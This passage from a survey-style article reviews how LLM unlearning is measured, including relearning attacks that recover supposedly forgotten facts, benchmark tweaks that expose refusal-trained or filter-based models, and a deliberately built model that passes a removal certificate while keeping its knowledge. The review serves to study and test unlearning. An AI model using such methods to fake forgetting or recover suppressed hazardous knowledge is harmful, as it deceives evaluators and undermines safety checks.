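| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SSD (weakens selected weights) | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining without the class | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.0 |

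Eight methods went above 80% at some layer on both datasets: four from the table, plus fine-tuning, AdvNegGrad, L1-Sparse and UNSIR. By the paper's criterion, these methods only suppressed the class. (After fine-tuning, the model still recognised 46.9% of birds, so it had hardly forgotten them.) SSD, Bad-T and CF-K showed much less restoration, and EU-K showed none.

The last row of the table is a problem for this reading, because even retraining without the class counts as suppression. Jang and colleagues explain that the retraining started from a model pretrained on a large image collection, which had already taught it general features that fit birds and gas pumps. That is plausible, but the test would probably give a high score anyway, because the researchers supply the missing information from the original model's response to the same image. With $\alpha = 10$, they supply much more than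 the original contained. A feature with a value of 2 in the original and 0.5 in the unlearned model becomes 15.5. High accuracy then shows that the later layers still respond to the features, not that the unlearned model had kept them.

Conversely, EU-K's score of 0% could suggest deletion even though the features are fully intact. This would happen if the reset layers all come after the layer under test. The two models' activations at that layer would then be identical, so the formula would change nothing and accuracy would stay at 0%. The paper does not specify which layers the team reset.

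The result does not carry over directly to language models. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and cannot refuse, and recognising a class differs from recalling one fact about one person. Jang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights, so finding features does not prove that a model has learned something.

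### Neurons that hide an answer

When Yang and colleagues found that many unlearned models push away from the right answer, they named the neurons responsible *spurious unlearning neurons*. Their measure of a neuron's influence on an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h_i},$$

the neuron's activation times the effect of a small change in it on the answer's probability. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it.

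Suppose one neuron's influence on the right answer goes from +0.20 before unlearning to +0.18 afterwards, while another's goes from −0.05 to −0.40. Support for the answer has fallen by 0.02 and opposition has grown by 0.35. The model may now answer wrongly, but nearly all the original support for the right answer remains. In the real models, Yang and colleagues compared the totals for the neurons with the largest changes of each kind. When the unlearning method was gradient difference, support for the answer fell only in the last layers. The new opposition appeared mostly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a token draws information from, which suggests that the model was cutting off access to the fact.

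Like a CAD score based on probabilities, this measure could be inaccurate for a model that refuses, because support for the answer could seem to shrink even though the model still knows the fact. This error would make hidden knowledge look erased, so it cannot explain why the team found so much opposition.

The researchers checked the diagnosis by retraining Llama-3.2-3B on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing it on the rest. One of the unlearning methods was DPO with "I can't answer the question." as the preferred reply. They used three-option questions about celebrities, on which every model started at 0%, and open questions from TOFU, scored by ROUGE.

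| Method | Celebrities, 10% (accuracy) | Celebrities, 30% (accuracy) | TOFU before (ROUGE) | TOFU, 10% (ROUGE) | TOFU, 30% (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 19.5 | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 19.3 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| DPO towards a refusal | 31.6 | 46.7 | 19.6 | 87.4 | 88.7 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| SSIUU (the proposed remedy) | 14.8 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 |

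The TOFU result for DPO is strong evidence that a refusing model can keep the knowledge it refuses to give. The forget set had 40 questions, so the smaller attack trained the model on about four of them. Its overlap score on the others rose from 19.6 to 87.4, close to the original model's 90.4. Learning to answer in the usual form again would raise the score somewhat, but the gradient-ascent model reached only 48.7 after the same training.

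This seems to conflict with the depth score of 0.686 for the best DPO model in the UDS study. But the two teams trained their models differently. Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest learning rate that worked and stopped as soon as the TOFU score fell to the level of mismatched answers. Lee and colleagues trained for five or ten passes and picked the configuration with the best overall result. The gentler training used by Yang and colleagues may have left more of the knowledge in place. Or the depth score may count some late blocking as removal. Testing the same model both ways would distinguish the two explanations.

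The celebrity results are harder to interpret. The forget set has only about 33 questions, and the researchers tested only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly and that they had not used for retraining. A model that repeated its old mistakes would therefore score below the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracies near 70% are good evidence of stored knowledge, but a score of 15% could mean either that the model had lost the knowledge or that retraining had hardly changed it.

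Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. At each training step it compares the negative influences with their values at the previous step:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-}\sum_{(x,y)} \big(A_i^{\text{previous}} - A_i^{\text{current}}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the weights that currently work against the answer. (For speed, the penalty uses individual weights in place of neurons.) Training can therefore reduce support for the answer more cheaply than it can build up opposition. SSIUU had the smallest recovery in every retraining test on Llama's celebrity facts, and on TOFU it lowered the score after the smaller attack from gradient difference's 45.4 to 31.8. After training on 1,000 unrelated instructions, however, its TOFU score of 21.1 was no better than gradient difference's 21.0.

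A logit lens test also supports SSIUU. In layers 18 to 27 of the gradient-difference model, the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was still treating the right answer differently from the others. With SSIUU, the figure was about 50%. The changes in neuron influence are weaker evidence for SSIUU, because its penalty directly trains a closely related quantity.

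### Scattered activations

The measure proposed by Peleg and colleagues needs no earlier version of the model. They start with a question and its answer, then write an anonymised copy in which "Harry Potter" becomes "Alex Ryden" and "Hogwarts" becomes "Crystal Academy". The model reads both texts. With $h(q)$ for the average activation over the original text and $h(a)$ for the average over the copy, the difference is

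$$\Delta v = h(q) - h(a).$$

Both texts have the same grammar, so the subtraction should remove most of its effect and leave the model's associations with the names. Peleg and colleagues expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and to scatter if it does not. They call the scatter *activation fragmentation*. To compute one of their scores, they split the questions into ten groups, average the differences in each group and scale each average to length 1. If the average cosine similarity between these scaled averages is $\bar c$, the mean squared distance between them is $2 - 2\bar c$. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.4, and unrelated directions give 2.

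The team compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten chat models that had not learned TOFU. The distance was larger for the invented authors in all ten. In the Llama-3-8B model it was 0.423 for Harry Potter and 1.268 for TOFU, but in Qwen2.5-14B the two values were almost the same, at 1.116 and 1.151.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The main results give an extremely large standardised difference (Cohen's $d$) of 18.9 for this distance. When the researchers extracted the activations again from nine models, it was 0.74 with the same number of groups, and no longer statistically significant. It was 3.0 when they measured every model at 80% of its depth. They report a value of 21.5 for the squared-cosine version and say it separates the subjects correctly in all ten models, but their published table for individual models shows the reverse order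 in two.

Repeated replacements are another possible explanation, because they would make the differences line up even if the model had no knowledge of the characters. The Harry Potter questions keep returning to the same few characters, so the same replacements recur. The TOFU questions come from a pool of 200 authors, and each author gets a different new name. The team's further comparisons, with more Harry Potter questions and with Star Wars, also repeat replacements. An invented series with a recurring cast would be a better control, because no model could contain knowledge of it.

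Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and tried to recover the lost knowledge. Their version of DPO uses answers from the retain set as the preferred responses, so none of the five methods trains the model to refuse. In separate recovery tests, they put five worked examples in the prompt, added a steering vector, and searched for a string of characters that would draw out the answer when added to the question.

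| Recovery test | Measure of activations | Rank correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | distance between groups | −0.51 |
| Steering vector | spread of the differences | +0.48 |
| Added characters | spread of the raw activations | +0.45 |

More scatter is associated with less recovery in the first test but more recovery in the other two. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that examples in a prompt work through one coherent direction, while the other attacks work better when there are more directions to exploit. The correlations come from about 45 runs and account for only around a quarter of the variation in rank. The search for added characters used just five questions per run, so its success rates are rough.

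The paper presents fragmentation as a way to predict robustness without running attacks. But an examiner would need to know which attack to expect before judging whether a high score indicated robustness. Some layer-by-layer correlations are as strong as −0.89, but they come from 11 to 15 runs and a search over many combinations of layers and measures.

### Choosing between the measures

The four measures differ in what an examiner needs before using them.

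| Measure | Original model | Retrained reference | Other requirements | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | yes | yes, but not for ranking | questions with the fact marked in each answer | intervention |
| Restoring features | yes | no | labelled images and a sparse autoencoder | intervention |
| Neuron influence | yes | no | questions and answers | observation |
| Fragmentation | no | no | questions, answers and anonymised copies | observation |

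An outside examiner who receives only the finished model can measure only fragmentation, whose link to knowledge is the least certain of the measures. A developer normally has the original model too, so they could compute UDS, at least for ranking.

UDS and restoration move activations in opposite directions, so they test different things. UDS puts activations from the unlearned model into the original model. If the original model then answers correctly, that is evidence that those activations carried the fact. Restoration puts activations from the original model into the unlearned model, and a correct answer there is evidence that the unlearned model can still use the features when it receives them. The UDS evidence is more relevant for a model that merely refuses.

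Observation takes less effort, but an observer has to assume that the signal means the same thing before and after unlearning. The "historical fiction" example shows how a shift in the activations can make that assumption false. Neuron influence is also limited because it relies on gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes, so Yang and colleagues had to retrain the model to show that the opposition they had observed was hiding something.

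All four measures depend on activations, so they could miss a fact that is still in the weights if the question no longer activates it after unlearning. UDS would then be close to 1.

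## Tests of the unlearning benchmarks themselves

Most unlearning papers base their claims on benchmark scores. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined 72 papers from that year in a public list and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions to forget and another to retain. TOFU and WMDP accounted for 31%. The team then made small changes to the questions and retested models that had scored well. They did not use jailbreaks, nonsense strings or access to the weights, so an ordinary user might ask the altered questions.

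### Small changes to the questions

The first change was to put two TOFU questions in one prompt. The first question was about the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, in the forget set), and the second was about the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, in the retain set). As intended, the retrained reference model got the first wrong and the second right. A model given TOFU's refusal training replied only "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts the input, did not flag the combined prompt, and the model named both authors.

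The same thing happened on the full set of pairs. The refusal-trained model and ECO answered retain questions much worse when a forget question was asked alongside them. Gradient ascent scored nearly the same with or without the forget question, though its score was lower to begin with.

Paired questions can therefore expose a model that either refuses or answers a prompt as a whole. They don't show whether a refusing model has kept its knowledge of who Abilov is, because a model without that knowledge would also refuse both questions if it handled prompts the same way. ECO's reply is better evidence of retained knowledge, since it contained his name.

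Thaker and colleagues also changed WMDP's retain questions, which come from MMLU. They replaced one wrong option, chosen at random, with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the material to be unlearned. They dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option might have been right. The new option should, if anything, make a question easier, and the original Zephyr-7B generally improved. But the RMU model's score across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra adversarial training scored below chance in every subject tested. On the unmodified MMLU questions, the RMU model had scored only one point below the original model, so the benchmark had made its forgetting look much more selective than it was.

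Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated this test with a longer list of terms. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and another method, SCRUB, changed by less than two points. The researchers suggest that these methods make the forbidden terms improbable, so an option containing one is easy to reject. The weakness seems to come from how RMU works rather than from unlearning in general.

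ECO's WMDP score turned out to depend on a heading. The standard evaluation software puts a line above each question that names its subject. Many retain subjects had names like "college biology", and the WMDP subjects did not contain the word "college". When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the accuracy of ECO's classifier fell to 37%, worse than tossing a coin. (They tested the first version of ECO, from June 2024.)

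### Filters that score as well as unlearning

In an earlier paper, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), largely the same team used prompts and filters to test how well a model could do on these benchmarks with no change to its weights.

For the Harry Potter books, the model was told to answer as if it had never heard of the series. GPT-4 then rated how much familiarity with the books the answers showed, from 0 to 5. The prompt halved Llama-2-7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same prompt, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, though the difference in size makes that comparison loose. The prompt also reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, its accuracy was 55.7%.

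On TOFU the prompt had no effect, so the team put a filter after the model. If the filter found a forget-set author, it replaced the answer with a refusal. The table gives the results for TOFU's largest forget set. The last row comes from the later benchmark paper.

| Filter | Forget questions refused (%) | Retain questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer mentions a listed author | 92.2 | 99.5 |
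| Llama-2-7B, asked the same | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 | 93 |
| Search for the author's name in the answer | 92 | 100 |
| Search for the name in the question and answer | 99.7 | 100 |

The last filter is an ordinary text search. It missed one question, which gave only the author's surname. Its forget and retain scores are close to perfect, although the model behind it still contains all the knowledge that was supposed to be removed.

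WMDP has no list of names to search for, so Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to spot its questions. A classifier trained on the articles supplied for unlearning did no better than chance. One trained on half of the test questions reduced accuracy to 31.7% in biology and 39.8% in cybersecurity, compared with 31.2% and 28.2% for RMU. It also did less damage to virology, a neighbouring subject in the retain set, where accuracy was 49.4% with the classifier and 25.9% with RMU. But the classifier had an advantage over RMU because it had seen questions in the format of the test.

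### Why forget quality is stricter than accuracy

TOFU's own main measure would catch these filters, as Thaker and colleagues admit. That measure, forget quality, comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retrained reference. For each value $r$, let $F_{\text{unl}}(r)$ be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_{\text{ret}}(r)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test takes the largest gap between them:

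$$D = \max_r \big|F_{\text{unl}}(r) - F_{\text{ret}}(r)\big|.$$

With $n$ questions, the p-value is approximately

$$p \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-k^2 n D^2}.$$

Suppose a refusing model still favours the right answers, so that 90% of its ratios are below 0.5, compared with 40% for the retrained model. Then $D$ is at least 0.5. With the 400 questions of TOFU's largest forget set, $nD^2$ is at least 100 and the p-value is below $10^{-40}$, so the model fails the test. A model that has learned to avoid the right answers also fails, because its ratios are too high. Once a model matches the retrained model, making the right answers even less likely lowers its forget quality. If the test measured only the accuracy of written replies, both the refusing model and the avoiding model would get a perfect score for unlearning.

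A text search gets no score because it blocks every answer containing the author's name. Right and wrong answers can then both have a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined.

A low forget quality is easier to interpret than a high one, because even a near-perfect score may mean only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. With 400 questions, a gap of 0.1 between the two distributions gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the model fails at the usual 5% level. With the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest forget set, the same gap gives a p-value of 0.99. The test also compares the distributions as wholes, so it would miss a model that keeps some facts and suppresses others if the overall spread of ratios happened to match.

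### Questions and documents that mix the two sets

Hu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, BLUR, includes paired questions for TOFU, the Harry Potter books, WMDP and RWKU (a benchmark about 200 real celebrities). Real questions can mix the forget and retain sets more closely than these pairs do. For example, someone who asks whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines is asking about medicine, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can be used as a weapon.

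The scores measure how much of the original model's answer to a retain question survives in the unlearned model's answer. These are the figures for gradient ascent:

| Benchmark | Retain question alone | Retain question paired with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The other methods show similar falls. But Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's scores on the pairs, and that model's wording changes too. In one of their examples, it begins its statement of Euler's theorem quite differently when another question comes first. Part of each fall would therefore have happened without any unlearning. None of the methods in this test trains the model to refuse, so the clearest result for a refusing model is still the one from 2024.

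BLUR's relearning results also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. On RWKU, training on lorem ipsum lowered the overlap for all three methods tested (from 0.30 to 0.26 for SCRUB), although BLUR says every relearning set recovered some knowledge.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) designed their benchmark DUSK to address a different kind of overlap. A newspaper may demand the removal of its report on an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. The model should then lose the newspaper's wording and anything only the newspaper reported, but keep the facts that appear in both.

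To test this, the team invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents. Each of the other 60 appears in only one, with 12 in each document. One document is the forget set. The model should forget the 12 professors who appear only in that document and keep what it knows about the 60 shared ones, but not the document's phrasing.

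Seven measures cover the forgotten wording, the 12 unique professors, the 60 shared ones, the professors found only in the other documents, general ability, privacy, and behaviour on the retained text. The privacy measure adapts the attack from MUSE. If $A$ is the attack's AUROC, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

and 0 is ideal. The comparison with a retrained model is necessary here, because even that model has read about 60 of the professors and will find parts of the forgotten document familiar.

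Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods. Most could remove the wording, but often failed to erase the deeper knowledge without damaging the shared facts.

A model that refuses every question about the forgotten document would do badly on DUSK, because it would fail the questions about the 60 shared professors. A model that refuses only questions about the 12 unique professors could do very well on all the question-based measures. DUSK scores forgetting by ROUGE-L, where lower is better, and a refusal has little overlap with the reference answer. The privacy measure is the most likely to catch this model, because training a model to decline questions doesn't necessarily lower the probability it assigns to the document's own text.

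The team also found a problem that affects any benchmark of invented facts. When they first asked GPT-4 to make up the professors, it gave 2010 as the graduation year in almost 40% of cases. A model that had never seen the profiles could get many of the graduation-year questions right by guessing 2010. They needed four rounds of changes to their prompts to spread the answers out.

### Testing the metrics on known models

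*OpenUnlearning* evaluates the metrics rather than the questions, using the tests of faithfulness and robustness that the UDS study later adapted. It compares 12 metrics on versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with TOFU's largest forget set. Thirty models learned the facts from question-answer pairs, biographies or paraphrases, because a good metric should detect a fact however it was worded in training. Another 30 learned from similar material without the facts.

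ROUGE had an AUROC of 0.79 for separating models that had the knowledge from models that lacked it. If one picks a model at random from each group, the model that lacks the knowledge has the higher ROUGE score about one time in five.

In the robustness test, ROUGE scored 0.93 for stability when the researchers rounded the models' weights, but only 0.48 when they trained the models on the forget set again. Many models that had passed according to ROUGE regained the answers faster than the retrained reference learned them.

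Like the UDS study, the faithfulness test includes no refusing models. Researchers could easily add a third group by giving the 30 knowledgeable models a prompt that tells them to refuse, as in Chen and colleagues' first control. The AUROC between that group and the ignorant group would directly measure how well a metric distinguishes refusal from forgetting, and ROUGE could well score below 0.5.

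### Distance from the retrained reference

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how far unlearned models end up from a retrained one. They trained nine small models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, on four invented facts to forget and four to keep. The retrained reference models had the same training without the four facts to forget. Five random seeds per model gave 45 cases, from which they produced 820 unlearned models.

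The unlearning methods fall into two families. *Restoration* methods aim to undo the learning. One trains the model to reproduce the predictions it made on the forget facts before it learned them, and another subtracts a task vector. *Suppression* methods, here gradient ascent and NPO, lower the probability of the answers. A model's distance from the reference model is the KL divergence of its predictions from the reference model's, averaged over the answers to both sets of facts.

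| Setting | Restoration | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | about 2 to 4 | about 5 to 7 |
| TOFU (the model Phi-1.5) | about 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Yang and Yeung compared the families on the invented facts at the same level of forgetting, and the gap remained after they tried 32 settings for the suppression methods. Compared with the reference, those methods made the forgotten answers far too improbable and the retained answers much too probable.

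The small distances are weak evidence that restoration removes more knowledge, though, because they were measured on the same phrasings used in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the facts, the models with adequate distances gave the supposedly forgotten answers about 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never learned (a difference of 2.82 in the natural logarithm). A model can thus be close to the reference on familiar wording and still retain the answer. The prediction-matching method, one of the two that produced the small distances, did especially badly. None of its models passed the paper's final test, because they kept the facts in other wordings. Forgetting by subtracting a task vector carried over better to new wordings but damaged the facts the models were meant to keep.

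The retrained model used as the reference also varies, because chance in training makes each retrained model slightly different. When two retrained models were compared on single facts, the 90th percentile of the difference ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across model families, on the same logarithmic scale. A test can't reasonably require an unlearned model to match the reference more closely than retrained models match each other.

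#### Certifying removal without a reference

Developers usually have no retrained model, so Yang and Yeung looked for a test that doesn't need one. For each forget fact, they measured how much less probable the answer was in the unlearned model than in the base model, which had never learned it. They did the same for 16 invented facts that no model had learned. A model failed if the forget facts were significantly more familiar by this measure than the invented ones. The test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44.

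Yang and Yeung then built a model to pass the test without removing any knowledge. They subtracted 10 from the original model's logits for the answers it was supposed to forget. The model passed in 28 of the 45 cases, because the test detects only too little forgetting. It still passed in 12 cases when they also required those answers to be about as probable as in the retrained reference and checked for damage elsewhere. Yang and Yeung conclude that detecting these cases takes further training or access to the model's internals. So a comparison with the retrained reference doesn't guarantee removal either, if it uses only the model's outputs.

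The test is also limited on TOFU, because a model can partly guess the benchmark's answers from their style. Under the test, a forgotten fact should look like one the model never learned, but the retrained reference model gives TOFU's answers a much higher probability than it would if they were entirely new to it. As a result, the test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and no realistic amount of forgetting would have let them pass.

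Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this point. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to an examiner without a reference. A retrained model would know the forgotten fact in the first situation, because it could work the fact out from the retained data, but not in the second. The right amount of forgetting therefore differs between them. A rule that uses only what the examiner can see must pick the same unlearned model in both, and under the proof's assumptions that choice is wrong in at least one. The result leaves open whether access to the weights or the training process would help.

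The experiments used small models and only four forget facts per case, and they did not include refusal training among the methods. The test also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, which normally doesn't exist for knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as the knowledge WMDP covers.

### What should count as unlearning

Researchers also disagree about what these scores should measure. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods judged against the retrained reference. They would classify refusal as alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer wants.

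The best argument for comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the disputed data is that the comparison covers abilities as well as text. Suppose a company trains its model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove it. The model could refuse to reproduce any of that text and still be better at mathematics because of it, and it would pass a benchmark that checks only for the text. A retrained model would lack any ability that came from the disputed data, so the comparison shows both what must be removed and what may stay. If a fact also appears in authorised sources, the retrained model will still state it, and a model that refuses to do so withholds more than the request required.

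The case for accepting refusal is strongest when users can reach a model only through a service its developer controls. Thaker and colleagues argue that deletion makes most sense when a model's weights are private, because nobody can take the data back once the weights are public. Users of a private model see only its outputs, which a filter can control as well as fine-tuning can. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had shown that fine-tuning was harder to reverse than a filter was to evade. They add that an ordinary user can't run TOFU's comparison, because it takes access to both the unlearned and the retrained model. A refusal may even be better for the user, since a retrained model may invent an answer, as Yoon and colleagues accept.

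That argument depends on conditions that can change. Thaker and colleagues assume curious but honest users who don't attempt jailbreaks, and a developer who never releases the weights. They also note that someone who can query the model before and after the change may learn from the difference. Hu and colleagues point out that a stock reply such as "I don't know" may reveal what the developer removed.

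The dispute is partly about words, since each side is describing a legitimate aim. The aims call for different measures.

| Aim | Suitable measures | Can a refusing model succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of specified data | forget quality, or distance from a retrained reference on new wordings, with tests of abilities the data may have taught | no |
| Keep users of a controlled service from seeing something | graded replies to reworded, paired and adversarial questions, plus the rate of needless refusals | yes |
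| Keep dangerous knowledge from someone who has the weights | forced-choice accuracy and relearning tests with a baseline | no |

Lowering a model's WMDP scores is not unlearning under Yoon and colleagues' definition, because WMDP doesn't specify any training data to delete. Thaker and colleagues would call it "censorship" or "alignment" instead. Yoon and colleagues accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each comes with a stated guarantee and evidence that supports it.

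Xu and colleagues go further and consider the whole system. A chatbot may also keep the information in a search index, a cache or a memory of earlier conversations, so it could give the forgotten answer even if its model were identical to the retrained reference.
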